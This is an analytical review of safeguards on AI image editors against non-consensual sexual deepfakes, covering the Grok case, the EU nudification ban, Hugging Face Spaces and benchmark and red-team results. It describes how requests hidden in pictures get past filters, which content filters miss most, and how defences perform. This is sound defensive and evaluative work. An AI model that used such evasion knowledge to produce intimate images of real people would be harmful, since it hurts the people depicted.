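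By then at least eight countries had taken some action, according to *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* (Jahangir, 2026). Malaysia blocked Grok and restored access after X added safeguards. In India, X blocked more than 3,500 pieces of content and deleted over 600 accounts, but officials reportedly wanted it to fix the underlying policy failures. Canada's privacy commissioner is asking whether X and xAI had valid consent to use people's personal data in this way.

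A court in Amsterdam has since forbidden Grok to create nude images of people without their consent, on penalty of €100,000 a day, according to *Голландский суд запретил Grok «раздевать» людей без их согласия* in the Russian trade publication Sostav. The court found that processing pictures of real people without their consent violated their privacy under European data protection law. This approach doesn't require deciding whether the finished picture is explicit enough to be obscene.

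The European investigation still had no outcome when Vergnolle (2026) wrote about it on 3 December in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. She points out that none of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok as a possible risk. In her view, X should have assessed Grok because it was either part of X's service or closely connected to it. She therefore asks whether Europe needed another law or just firmer enforcement of the one it had.

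Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX on 23 November. By then SpaceX owned both X and xAI. Virginia alleges that the company "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to attract users and marketed a "spicy mode" for nudity (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). The state wants $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law. The company replied that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place in Grok, and that the authorities should prosecute people who try to make them.

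### Evasion or absence

If Virginia is right, most of the people who made these pictures simply asked for an edit and got it, without evading anything. Vergnolle likewise argues that Grok's safeguards were removed or never built, and cites internal documents according to which its safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. These claims come from one side of a lawsuit and from a critic, but they fit reports that users got such edits with a simple command.

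The evidence is less clear for the period after X changed the function in January. The Amsterdam court found that users could still get around the filters despite the measures the company had announced, which suggests evasion. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that such pictures were still on the platform, but these could have been old pictures that were never removed rather than new ones made by Grok.

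Developers can't use the Grok case to estimate how often a working output classifier would have missed such an edit, because nobody outside the company knows which of the three million images were screened by one. The images do show that demand is high and that many people may suffer when nothing stops it.

### Open editors and a test page that made nothing

AI Forensics found an even clearer lack of safeguards on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing open AI models. The site also hosts Spaces, small apps that let people run a model in their browser. Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual content made without explicit consent. Bouchaud and Semenzin examined the apps, the models behind them and the requests people make.

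On 25 June 2026 they collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each, and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these showed any sign of checking the output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. Most of the output checks used Stable Diffusion's 2022 safety checker, whose concept list covers nudity and sex but cannot represent consent. Reading the code would not have revealed filters inside a model or an outside service that an app calls, so 3% may be somewhat too low.

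Missing filters matter less if the model itself won't make the picture. The researchers tested this by giving nine models, which powered the most prominent image-editing Spaces, a picture of a person and a single, direct request for partial nudity. They didn't disguise the request or try to get around any safeguard. Seven models complied. The report doesn't say whether the other two refused or produced something else.

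The person in the test picture was AI-generated, so the test harmed nobody. But the models had no reliable way to detect this, so they would presumably have handled a photograph of a real person in much the same way. That makes the result worrying, even though it comes from one request per model. It isn't an attack success rate in the usual sense, because the researchers weren't attempting an attack.

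Bouchaud and Semenzin put up their own image-editing Spaces to find out what people ask for. The pages looked functional but gave every user only an error message. The researchers recorded what users submitted, but not their accounts, IP addresses or device identifiers. In a week they collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A vision-language model sorted the submissions by content, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

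Of these submissions, 73% were sexual. The rest were ordinary jobs such as removing a background or restoring an old picture. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture. That is about 655 requests, or roughly six in ten of all submissions. Women were the subject in 95% of those cases. Recognisable people such as celebrities accounted for 3.6% of requests. A filter that protects famous faces would therefore have done little for most of the people in these pictures, although the researchers couldn't tell how many of them were real.

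Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound for such Spaces because they hadn't advertised theirs for sexual content. It would be a poor estimate for image editors in general, since people whose requests a commercial service refuses have a reason to try an open one, while somebody who wants to remove a background can use almost any editor. One user could also have reworded and resent a request dozens of times after getting error messages, and the researchers couldn't count users without account data. The experiment is still good evidence of demand, because people sent these requests without being invited to.

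Two days after AI Forensics published the study, US Senator Maggie Hassan sent Hugging Face a letter asking what review an image-editing Space had gone through before it became public (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). In an August update to *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics reported building a prototype that automatically finds Spaces capable of making such images. A host could use a similar tool to test apps directly instead of relying on their descriptions.

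### What the European ban covers

The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers apps made for undressing people. It also bars providers from offering a general image editor if intimate images without consent are a foreseeable and reproducible result, obtainable without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent them. Including general editors matters because dedicated apps are only part of the problem. Burton, in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X*, noted that when the British government confirmed its own plan to ban "nudification" tools, it was unclear whether the plan would cover multi-purpose systems like Grok.

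Safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and watching for abuse. Providers also have to consider foreseeable ways around them and respond when users find new ones. What is reasonable depends on the system, including whether its developer released it openly. A model that undresses people on a direct request and has no filter looks like a clear candidate for the ban, although one successful request doesn't prove the result is reproducible. Users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material.

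The ban may not cover many of the Grok pictures that led to it. It applies to realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and the regulation's introductory notes exclude partly nude pictures that show neither. One of the best-known Grok edits put a Swedish deputy prime minister in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico. Such an edit would often fall outside the ban, although it might still break data protection law or the provider's policy.

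A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small and medium-sized firms. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission also published draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

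UA.News reports that, by a German think tank's count, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still reachable that day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia hadn't yet appointed the authorities that are supposed to enforce the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

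## Requests carried by images compared with direct text prompts

The European ban depends partly on whether an image editor's safeguards are reasonable, which is hard to judge without knowing how often they work. The most useful measurements for requests that start from a picture come from EditSafetyBench, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues built for their November 2026 study of four editing systems. They varied the picture and the instruction separately, so their results show how much each affects what a system blocks.

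### How EditSafetyBench works

The researchers took 660 pictures from UnsafeBench, 30 safe and 30 unsafe from each of its eleven categories. People made half of the pictures, and image generators made the rest. The researchers used scores from OpenAI's moderation tool to leave out borderline cases.

The researchers paired every picture with the same nine instructions, for 5,940 pairs in total. Three neutral instructions asked to improve the picture's quality, adjust its brightness, or crop it. Three asked for a change that would reduce a risk, such as blurring private details. The other three were harmful requests to add unsafe content, make it more prominent, or make it more persuasive. The researchers published these three only in outline.

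All 5,940 pairs went to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini, and the online and local versions of Alibaba's Qwen editor, each on its default settings. A request counts as blocked if the system returns a refusal or a persistent error instead of a picture. The table shows the share of requests each system blocked. It omits the local Qwen model, which blocked nothing.

| Picture and instruction | Gemini | GPT | Qwen online |
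|---|---|---|---|
| Safe picture, neutral instruction | 10.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Safe picture, risk-reducing instruction | 11.2% | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| Safe picture, harmful instruction | 86.9% | 81.5% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe picture, neutral instruction | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% |
| Unsafe picture, risk-reducing instruction | 20.2% | 20.5% | 11.0% |
| Unsafe picture, harmful instruction | 87.3% | 81.7% | 12.3% |

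### Words changed the decision more than pictures did

Gemini blocked 87.1% of the requests with harmful instructions and GPT blocked 81.6%, counting both safe and unsafe pictures. When the picture was unsafe and the instruction neutral, they blocked only 24.2% and 22.4%.

Even those lower figures overstate how much the systems responded to the picture, because Gemini also blocked 10.6% of neutral edits to safe pictures, and GPT 6.8%. Replacing a safe picture with an unsafe one therefore raised the share blocked by only about 14 percentage points for Gemini and 16 for GPT, while replacing a neutral instruction with a harmful one raised it by about 75 points for both. When the instruction was harmful, the picture made almost no difference to the share blocked.

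The harmful instructions were probably easy to catch, though. Each had to suit 660 different pictures, so none could name a specific harm, and a general request to add something unsafe is fairly obvious. Someone who wanted a particular violating image would word the request differently, so the systems might block fewer harmful requests from real users.

GPT was also inconsistent across harmful instructions. It blocked one every time and another only two thirds of the time, although OpenAI's moderation tool gave both the same score. Yang and colleagues suspect that GPT was reacting to particular words rather than to the meaning.

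The paper describes Qwen's online service as a weaker version of the same pattern and suggests that it uses a basic text filter, but the reported block rates look more like those of a weak picture filter. The service blocked about 12% of requests with an unsafe picture and 2% of those with a safe one, more or less regardless of the instruction.

### The exception for sexual content

Sexual pictures had a much stronger effect. Across all nine instructions, GPT allowed 60.4% of the edits to safe pictures in the sexual category but 14.8% of the edits to unsafe ones. Gemini allowed 65.2% and 24.4%, respectively. The gap was wider for Qwen's online service, at 58 percentage points.

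These shares mix harmful and harmless instructions, but they are low enough to give a minimum block rate for the harmless ones. Even if every edit GPT allowed on unsafe sexual pictures came from the six neutral and risk-reducing instructions, it still blocked at least 78% of those requests. Across all unsafe pictures, it blocked an average of 21% of requests with the same six instructions, so the average for the other ten categories can't have been more than 16%. For Gemini, the same calculation gives at least 63% for sexual pictures and at most 18% for the other categories.

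The researchers say companies have become good at building nudity classifiers after using them for over a decade, whereas hate and politics depend more on context. In the hate category, GPT allowed 65.9% of the edits to safe pictures and 68.1% of the edits to unsafe ones. With only 30 pictures in each group, a two-point difference is not meaningful, so these results give no sign that the hateful content affected GPT's decisions. The 46-point difference for sexual pictures is far too large to attribute to the small sample.

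An editor can give a lot of weight to the picture if its developer has a good enough classifier. GPT's strict filtering of sexual content may lead it to block more edits to safe pictures. It blocked 39.6% of all edits to the safe pictures in that category, compared with 31.8% for safe pictures in general. Gemini did not show this pattern.

### Which allowed edits are failures

Some of the allowed edits were reasonable. The benchmark's political category includes politicians, ballot boxes and protests, and its health category includes the treatment and prevention of disease. Letting a teacher brighten a photograph of a polling station, for example, would be harmless. According to the researchers' survey, Google's current policy doesn't address political images.

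If the political, health and spam categories were permitted, a system that perfectly enforced the other eight would block 73% of neutral edits to pictures labelled unsafe, rather than all of them. Gemini and GPT blocked far less than 73%, so the broad definitions explain only part of the result.

Sharpening a picture that really is hateful or violent remains debatable. A sharper copy can help harmful material spread, but the material already exists and the edit may not add any harm.

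### Harmless edits that the systems blocked

The researchers think a system should allow neutral edits to safe pictures and risk-reducing edits to any picture. Gemini blocked 14.0% of these requests and GPT blocked 11.5%. About half of the mistakes were blocked requests to make an unsafe picture less harmful, for example by obscuring the violent part of a photograph. Both systems blocked about a fifth of such requests, almost the same rate as for requests to brighten the same pictures.

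Yang and colleagues also tested 200 everyday pictures from MagicBrush, an image editing dataset. Gemini blocked 3.6% of the harmless edits to these pictures, and GPT blocked 0.7%. The researchers compare these rates with the 14.0% and 11.5% above, but this exaggerates the difference because the earlier rates include edits to unsafe pictures and the everyday set has none. Calculated from the table, the earlier rates for safe pictures alone are 10.9% for Gemini and 7.0% for GPT.

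The gap is still large after correction. GPT was ten times as likely to block a harmless edit when the safe picture being edited came from one of the risk categories. For instance, a photograph of a fencing lesson might look too much like a fight.

GPT also blocked more harmful instructions when the safe picture paired with them came from a risk category (81.5%) than when it came from the everyday set (68.5%). It seems to have responded to a picture's general theme more than to whether the picture contained anything prohibited, which would explain why it blocked some harmless edits and missed some unsafe pictures.

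### Newer models and missing tests

EditSafetyBench records whether an edit was allowed, not what picture it produced, so some of the edits it counts as allowed may have produced harmless pictures. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* describes Google's Nano Banana Pro modifying text prompts to produce safer images, and an image editor could do something similar. Checking for this would require examining the finished pictures.

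Google and OpenAI have also both released newer image models than the ones in the study, and Yang and colleagues warn that companies may change their filters at any time. All 5,940 requests cost $232 and took 10 hours for Gemini, and cost $65 and took 29 hours for GPT, so an outside group could afford to repeat the test after every release.

EditSafetyBench contains no text-only requests. It can show that words affect an editor's decision more than pictures do, but not how often the same content would get through if the user asked for it in text alone.

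### What a prompt filter adds

OpenAI's April 2026 tests of Images 2.0 give a rough idea of how much protection a system loses when its prompt filter has no useful information to judge a request by. The company generated one image from each of 3,112 adversarial prompts. An automated grader, using the consensus of ten judgements, found that 685 of the images violated the policy.

The output classifier, which OpenAI calls the image layer, caught 598 images. The prompt filter caught 529, most of which the output classifier also caught. Together they stopped 658.

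If the prompt filter flags nothing, the 60 images that only it caught will also get through. This raises the number missed from 27 to 87, or from 3.9% to 12.7% of the violating images. The table also shows this calculation for the version that reasons before generating an image.

| | Standard version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Violating images | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the output classifier | 598 | 357 |
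| Caught only by the prompt filter | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed if the prompt filter catches nothing | 87 (12.7%) | 107 (23.1%) |

The last row is calculated from text-prompt data, not measured on edits. The calculation assumes that the output classifier works just as well when the request starts from a picture, and that the violating images are equally hard to recognise. Both assumptions could be wrong. Yang and colleagues found that neutral words lowered the score that OpenAI's moderation tool gave an unsafe picture, and such words might also make an output classifier that reads the prompt less likely to flag an unsafe picture.

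The provider can also check the uploaded image. To make up for the prompt filter, this check would have to catch 60 of the 87 images that the output classifier misses, or 69%. It might do so if the edit changed the picture a lot. If the user only brightened the picture, the check would probably catch far fewer, because OpenAI uses the same monitor for the uploaded and finished images and it is likely to miss both.

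In a caption round trip, the loss should be smaller than in the table if the company runs the caption through its prompt filter. The filter then has some text to check, though the caption may be less revealing than a user's own request.

An upload can weaken other protections besides the prompt filter. Only 22.0% of the prompts in OpenAI's test led to a violating image, whereas a slight edit to a violating picture would nearly always produce one. If every edit did so and the input image weren't checked, a violating image would reach the user in 12.7% of attempts, compared with 0.9% in the text test.

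That is almost a fifteenfold increase. Losing the prompt filter multiplies the rate by a little over three, and a generator that always produces the violating image multiplies it by about four and a half. So the larger factor in this example is that the generator no longer produces harmless pictures, which a better prompt filter wouldn't fix.

All of these figures rely on the automated grader. If it misses the same violations as the filters, such as hate symbols hidden in ordinary scenes, the count of 685 leaves those images out. The true share of violating images that the filters miss would then be higher than 3.9%.

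### OpenAI's later figures

OpenAI released Images 2.5 on 8 September 2026 and reports the share of prompts that ended with a violating image on the user's screen. The share was 1.09% for Sunburst, the more precise of the two new models, and 1.41% for Flare, the faster one. For comparison, OpenAI reports 1.64% for Images 2.0.

In the April test, however, Images 2.0 showed a violating image for 27 of 3,112 prompts, or 0.9%. The September test on its own suggests that Sunburst was slightly safer than Images 2.0, although none of the differences between the models in the share of violating images shown was statistically significant. Comparing Sunburst's 1.09% in September with Images 2.0's 0.9% in April would make Sunburst look less safe, but the September prompts may have been harder, or the grader stricter.

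The September figures can't be used to update the calculation for a lost prompt filter because OpenAI no longer breaks them down by filter. OpenAI also gives no separate result for edits. The closest category, "other", combines image-based requests with religious satire, attempts to get round the safeguards, and compromising pictures of real people. Sunburst showed a violating image for 1.64% of the prompts in that category.

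This is a pity, because separate figures for edits could help show whether the new combined analysis of uploads and prompts works.

The results by category fit the exception for sexual content. Sunburst produced something harmless for only 10.4% of the sexual prompts, but the safeguards blocked nearly all the rest, and 0.52% ended with a violating image on the screen. For political prompts, the model produced something harmless 90.4% of the time, so the filters had far fewer images to block. If a user asked for an edit of a violating political picture instead, the model could lose that tendency to produce harmless images, and the filters would then have to recognise content that is harder for image classifiers to detect than nudity.

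These figures are for an older product. OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November, according to PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing*. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for Images 2.6 covering its safety evaluations and safeguards.

### Tests by people trying to get through

Yang and colleagues avoided deliberate attacks because they wanted to know how editors handle ordinary requests. *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (Hou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested deliberate attacks and reports that requests carried entirely by the picture succeeded 70.3% of the time with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and 80.9% with Nano Banana Pro. According to EURweb, the security company White Circle used text prompts and obtained prohibited nude images in 3.3% of its attempts on GPT-Image-2 and 9.5% on Nano Banana 2. The reported rates were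 higher on their successors, at 7.8% for GPT-Image-2.5-Flare and 20.7% for Nano Banana 2.1.

The two groups tested different models, asked for different things and counted success differently, so these numbers don't show that pictures get past filters many times more often than words do.

### Why the rates can't be ranked together

In the earlier example of a provider that bans pictures of clowns, testers send 100 requests for a clown and ask for three images each time. The system blocks 60 requests and returns three images for each of the other 40. Of those 120 images, 30 show a clown, and they come from 16 requests. Most of the clowns are vague, with a red nose and little else. Only eight requests produce an unmistakable one.

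| What a study might count | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests that returned a picture | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Returned images that show a clown | 30 of 120 (25%) |
| Requests with at least one clown in three images | 16 of 100 (16%) |
| Requests with an unmistakable clown | 8 of 100 (8%) |

Any of these could appear in a headline as the success rate, although the system and its filters are the same throughout.

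Hou and colleagues count an attack as successful if it passes the safeguards, which is closest to the first row. White Circle uses the third row, where one success in three images is enough. Its 20.7% for Nano Banana 2.1 could mean that as few as 6.9% of the images were violating, if each success involved only one, or as many as 20.7%, if each involved all three. OpenAI's 3.9% from April uses a different denominator, since it counts only images that the grader had already found to be violating. XSafeAI reports a "safe rate" of 52% for Nano Banana Pro on text prompts, where higher is better.

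The choice of judge can matter just as much. Hou and colleagues had five vision-language models and a group of people rate the same sample of edited pictures. The smallest model rated 27.8% of the pictures as valid edits with seriously harmful content, while another model rated 88.0% that way. People rated 75.1% that way. Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers used for their main results, came within 0.1 percentage points of the human figure, but its average severity score was higher.

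In White Circle's own paper, *RISE* (2026), human checks similarly lowered the success rate for GPT-Image-2, from 5.1% when a model did the scoring to the published 3.3%. Nudity is also one of the easier things to judge. White Circle found that people agree less about categories such as violence, where the answer may depend on whether a red liquid looks like blood.

Models that differ in attack success rate can produce seriously harmful output equally often. In tests by Hou and colleagues, the open image model BAGEL had no safeguards, so every attack on it counted as a success. But only 70.6% of the attacks produced a valid edit with seriously harmful content, the same share as for Nano Banana Pro, whose success rate was 19 points lower. Some models let a request through but fail to carry it out correctly, and return a blurry, meaningless or harmless picture, so a weak generator can have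 a high success rate without being especially dangerous.

Two tests of similar content can give opposite results on whether a new model is safer. White Circle found that GPT-Image-2.5-Flare produced prohibited nudity more than twice as often as GPT-Image-2. In OpenAI's September test, Flare showed a violating image for 1.04% of sexual prompts, half the rate for Images 2.0. OpenAI's percentages are consistent with two violating images for Flare and four for Images 2.0, so the apparent improvement could easily be chance.

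Differences in test method may also explain some of the disagreement, since OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts and White Circle's system adapts its requests. A developer can improve its score on a fixed set without becoming much better at stopping new requests. According to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, White Circle suggests that the newer models may have done poorly because they are better at following unusual instructions, or because developers put capability ahead of safety. There is no proof yet for either explanation.

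News reports can also confuse which model a result applies to. The headline of Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) attributes a 13% success rate to ChatGPT, but EURweb gives 13.3% as the figure for the much older DALL·E 3. Dmitrii Kharlapenko, an engineer at White Circle, told reporters that safety tests for image generators lack agreed minimum standards, and these studies support his claim.

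### The same request in words and in a picture

A fair comparison would give the same system the same request through an image and as a direct text prompt, with the same number of tries and the same judge. Earlier benchmarks often couldn't do this because they covered only text prompts. JailbreakDiffBench (Jin et al., 2025), which compared the seven image checkers, left image-to-image systems to future work.

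Hou and colleagues come closest. They took a fifth of their requests and tried each one in words as well as in the picture.

| Model | Passed, in words | Passed, in the picture | Seriously harmful, in words | Seriously harmful, in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 46.8% | 71.7% | 42.0% | 54.1% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 48.8% | 84.4% | 44.9% | 71.2% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 93.2% | 93.7% | 86.3% | 84.9% |

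Putting the request in an image instead of text clearly helped it get past the safeguards of the two better-guarded models. For GPT Image 1.5, though, the share of seriously harmful results rose by only 12 percentage points, about half the increase in the share of requests that passed. ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 already let through nearly all text requests, so using images could increase its pass rate only slightly.

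These are deliberate attacks, and the gap may be different for people who upload a picture and ask for a change. EditSafetyBench covers such people but has no matching text requests. Adding them would be fairly simple. The researchers could describe each unsafe picture in a sentence, ask the same system to generate it, and compare the results with those for a neutral edit. Somebody would also have to check the finished images, because a picture generated from a sentence may be much milder than the one the sentence describes.

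## Defences and what they cost

A filter that checks only the text of a request can't detect a violation in the picture. Most proposed defences therefore check more, such as the picture and instruction together, several versions of the result, or an account's history. These checks need extra computing and usually block some harmless requests as well. At the 3 billion images a week that OpenAI reports, raising the false alarm rate by one percentage point would block about 30 million more harmless images a week.

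### Judging the picture and the instruction together

A vision-language model can examine the source picture, the instruction and the finished image together. If it runs before generation, it has to predict what the edit will produce. If it runs afterwards, it can compare the result with the source, but the provider has already used the computing time to generate the image.

When OpenAI added its combined analysis of uploads and prompts, it also changed how it describes the monitor that checks inputs and outputs. In April, it described the monitor as reasoning about content policies, and in the September card it added that the monitor also reasons about the intent of the prompt. OpenAI hasn't reported how much either change helps with edits.

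Checking text and pictures together can also make an unsafe picture harder to detect. Yang and colleagues found that neutral words lowered the score OpenAI's moderation tool gave an unsafe picture, so a provider should also score the picture on its own.

OpenAI's April test gives another reason to keep the separate filters when adding a joint check. Of the 685 violating images, the output classifier missed 87 and the prompt filter missed 156. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 20 of the same images, which is close to the 27 reported in the April card. For the version that reasons before drawing, the expected number of shared misses was 56 and the actual number was 58. Two filters that read different things therefore seem to have largely different blind spots, and replacing them with a single model that reads everything would lose that advantage.

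Hou and colleagues proposed the best-measured joint check as a defence against their own attacks. Some open editors already run a vision-language model over the picture and instruction to work out what the user wants. The defence reuses that step's intermediate results and asks the model in text whether the edited image will be safe, appropriate and legal. The model reasons in words before it answers. Hou and colleagues expected this to help because developers have mostly done their safety training on text.

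They added the check to three open editors that had no filters, so every attack had previously counted as a success.

| Editor | Attacks that passed with the check | Seriously harmful results, before | Seriously harmful results, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (local version) | 66.9% | 90.3% | 61.7% |
| LongCat-Image | 71.9% | 80.5% | 57.6% |
| Flux 2.0 | 69.0% | 88.6% | 63.3% |

Stopping about a third of attacks is useful for a model that previously stopped none. The paper describes the protected Qwen editor as comparable to leading commercial systems. This is true of the attack success rate, since GPT Image 1.5 let through 70.3% of attacks. But 52.0% of the attacks on GPT Image 1.5 gave a seriously harmful result, compared with 61.7% for the protected Qwen.

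The check was also weakest against the content a provider would most want to block. It missed 88.7% of the attempts involving child abuse and 87.0% of those involving violence, but only 8.1% of the attempts to recover hidden information. Hou and colleagues say the check is less effective against fabricated or misleading information because spotting it requires up-to-date knowledge of the world. That doesn't explain the results for child abuse and violence, which got through more often than visual misinformation did (53.4%).

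To test how the check treats harmless requests, the researchers mixed about a tenth of the attacks with harmless pictures that carried similar visual instructions. The check recognised 75% of these attacks, which is hard to reconcile with the third it blocked in the main test. Without the reasoning step, it recognised only about half. Its AUC, which measures how well the scores separate attacks from harmless requests, was 75.7%, where guessing gives 50%. If the model gave only yes-or-no verdicts, this AUC and the 75% recognition rate would mean that it flagged about 24% of the harmless requests. That would be far too many for automatic blocking, but the check could still be used to choose which requests go to a slower, more accurate model.

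The check added only 2% to 3% to the running time because the editor had already processed the picture. It requires access to the editor's internals, so a company that builds on somebody else's hosted model can't add it.

### Training guards on nearly identical pictures

Piao and colleagues tried to train a guard model to detect the small changes that can turn a permitted picture into a prohibited one. They edited unsafe training pictures into safe copies, as they had done for their benchmark. They then trained a Qwen vision-language model on the results using reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each correct verdict.

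On the test of edited pictures under five policies, the guard averaged 49.4. The same model averaged 45.6 when trained on the ordinary pictures, so the edited copies helped, but the model scored 48.7 with no safety training. A gain of less than one point on 62 pairs of pictures is too small to show that the method works. The guard improved under the most permissive policy, from 47 to 54, but got worse under the strictest, from 70 to 66.

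The training pictures may also be flawed. If the safe copies were made with an editor and the unsafe pictures are originals, a guard can learn to treat traces of the editor as a sign of safety. Every result from an image editing product has such traces, so the guard could mistake unsafe results for safe ones. Developers could prevent this by also putting the unsafe pictures through the editor, with a change that leaves them unsafe.

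A guard can also overfit to one policy and fail to apply others. When Piao and colleagues fine-tuned the model in the usual way on the policy that permits everything, it classified every picture as safe under all five policies. Reinforcement learning on the same policy left its scores close to where they started.

Song and colleagues used pairs of examples with the same picture but different policies, and found these pairs essential for stable results. An image editor needs to both notice small changes and apply the product's policy, because the same change may be acceptable in one product and prohibited in another.

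### Classifying altered copies

A classifier that misses something in a picture may detect it in an altered copy. This works well for hate messages hidden in ordinary scenes. Qu and colleagues tried blurring the pictures, shrinking them, adjusting their colours and tracing their edges. The best combination was blurring the picture, then spreading its brightness values over the full range, which raises the contrast. This increased GPT-4o's recall from 3% to 70% and that of the older classifier Q16 from 21% to 82%. Blurring removes the windows and bricks that dominate the scene and leaves the large shape they form.

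That test used only hateful pictures, so it doesn't measure how many harmless pictures the classifiers would flag after the same treatment. A provider that blocks a picture when the classifier flags any copy will get more false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 2.9% of harmless pictures, as GPT-4o did in Jin and colleagues' comparison, and its errors on five copies are independent, it will flag 14% of harmless pictures at least once. The real figure should be lower because the copies resemble each other, unless the alterations confuse the classifier.

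The classifiers that Qu and colleagues trained for these pictures were given a fairer test, which included harmless illusions. The best one caught 94.7% of the hateful pictures, and about 7% of the pictures it flagged were harmless (a precision of 93.1%). Every picture in the test had something hidden in it, so the test gives little evidence of how the classifiers would perform on ordinary photographs.

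Extra copies take little compute to make, and classifying them multiplies only the compute used by the classifier. A provider could limit this increase by using the blurred copy only when a control image shaped the layout, since Qu and colleagues made these pictures that way.

### Generating nearby versions

*SC-Pro* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and alters the input to the generator. It targets prompts and pictures that an attacker has tuned to get past a checker. Such tuning tends to be fragile, so a slightly different input often produces an image that the checker catches.

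The system makes N versions of the request, including the original, by adding small changes to the embedding of the prompt or picture or to the generator's starting noise. It generates an image from each and runs the checker on all of them. Write f(xᵢ) = 1 if the checker passes image xᵢ and 0 if it doesn't. The request passes only if

(f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(x_N)) / N > T

where T is a threshold that the provider chooses. With 16 versions and a threshold of 0.75, at least 13 images have to pass.

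The table shows some of the results with 16 versions. The first row is for text prompts and the other two are for image edits. MultiHeaded is the classifier with one trained output for each category.

| Request and checker | Attacks passed, checker alone | Attacks passed, with probing | Harmless blocked, checker alone | Harmless blocked, with probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, Stable Diffusion checker | 67.3% | 18.7% | 1.3% | 11.3% |
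| Picture, Stable Diffusion checker | 79.2% | 8.2% | 2.2% | 13.1% |
| Picture, MultiHeaded | 26.2% | 8.2% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The apparently excellent result in the last row rests on picture tests with only 61 attacks, so 8.2% is five of them. Park and colleagues chose each threshold so that at least 85% of harmless images would pass. A live service would have to set its threshold without knowing which attacks it would face.

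The method could also help with ordinary edits, because it gives the provider, rather than the user, the benefit of repeated generation. For the hard source pictures in the earlier example, the classifier catches 54% of violating versions, so a single image has a 46% chance of passing. If the classifier's errors on versions of one source are independent, the chance that 13 or more of 16 pass is 0.4%. But if the classifier can't recognise a symbol at all, it will pass all 16 versions.

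The 13-of-16 rule blocks more of the harmless pictures that are borderline. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 30% of the versions of the football supporter in face paint. A single version would pass 70% of the time, but the picture would pass the 13-of-16 rule only about 25% of the time.

Generating 16 images for every request also takes a lot of computation. In the researchers' tests, the defence took 65 seconds. They cut this to 2.5 seconds by generating the test images with a faster, single-step model, but the results were less reliable. With the Stable Diffusion checker, 55% of the human-written attack prompts then passed, compared with 49% for the checker alone. They had no similarly fast model for image editing.

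Adding noise to the finished picture takes much less computation than generating new versions. It reduced the 67.3% in the table to 37.0%, which is well over half of the improvement from generating new versions. A provider could reasonably try adding noise first and generate new versions only for suspicious requests.

### Repairing a picture instead of refusing it

In *SafeEditor*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) propose a model that edits an unsafe picture after it has been generated. In each round, the model takes the prompt and the picture, describes what is wrong and produces an edited version, stopping when it has nothing left to change. To train it, they collected 27,253 examples of up to four rounds each. GPT-4o judged the pictures and rewrote the prompts, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated the new versions.

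SafeEditor raised the share of safe images from 85.3% to 94.4% on two sets of harmful prompts. PromptGuard, which modifies the prompt before generation, reached 96.9%, but its images matched users' requests much less well. They scored 25.1 on a standard measure of that match, compared with 32.6 for SafeEditor's images and 33.6 for the originals. Changing the prompt would help even less when the request is a picture with an instruction such as "make it brighter".

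In one test, SafeEditor refused 0.13% of the harmless pictures, while LlavaGuard blocked 10.5%, but this comparison doesn't count needless edits as false alarms. Zhang and colleagues count a picture as refused only if SafeEditor still rejects it after three rounds of editing. If it needlessly paints a jacket over someone's swimsuit and then accepts the result, the user has lost the picture they asked for, but the refusal rate doesn't change.

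The tests covered only pictures made from text. With an uploaded photograph, a silent repair could be worse than a refusal. A newspaper that asked for a brighter version of a riot photograph might get one without the weapons and print it without noticing. A provider that repairs uploads would need to tell the user what it changed. It might also have to pay for several extra generations, but only for pictures that fail the first check.

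### Changing the generator

Making a generator produce fewer violating images doesn't always reduce the number that users see. The reasoning version of Images 2.0 made far fewer violating images than the standard version, but based on the counts in the April card, nearly as many got past the filters (8.4 per 1,000 prompts, compared with 8.7). The reduction seems to have been mostly in images that the filters would have caught anyway.

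A better generator may still be worth having when the filters are weaker than OpenAI's. The test doesn't measure how such a generator affects other users, because all the prompts were adversarial. A model trained to turn bad requests into safe ones may also tone down some harmless requests.

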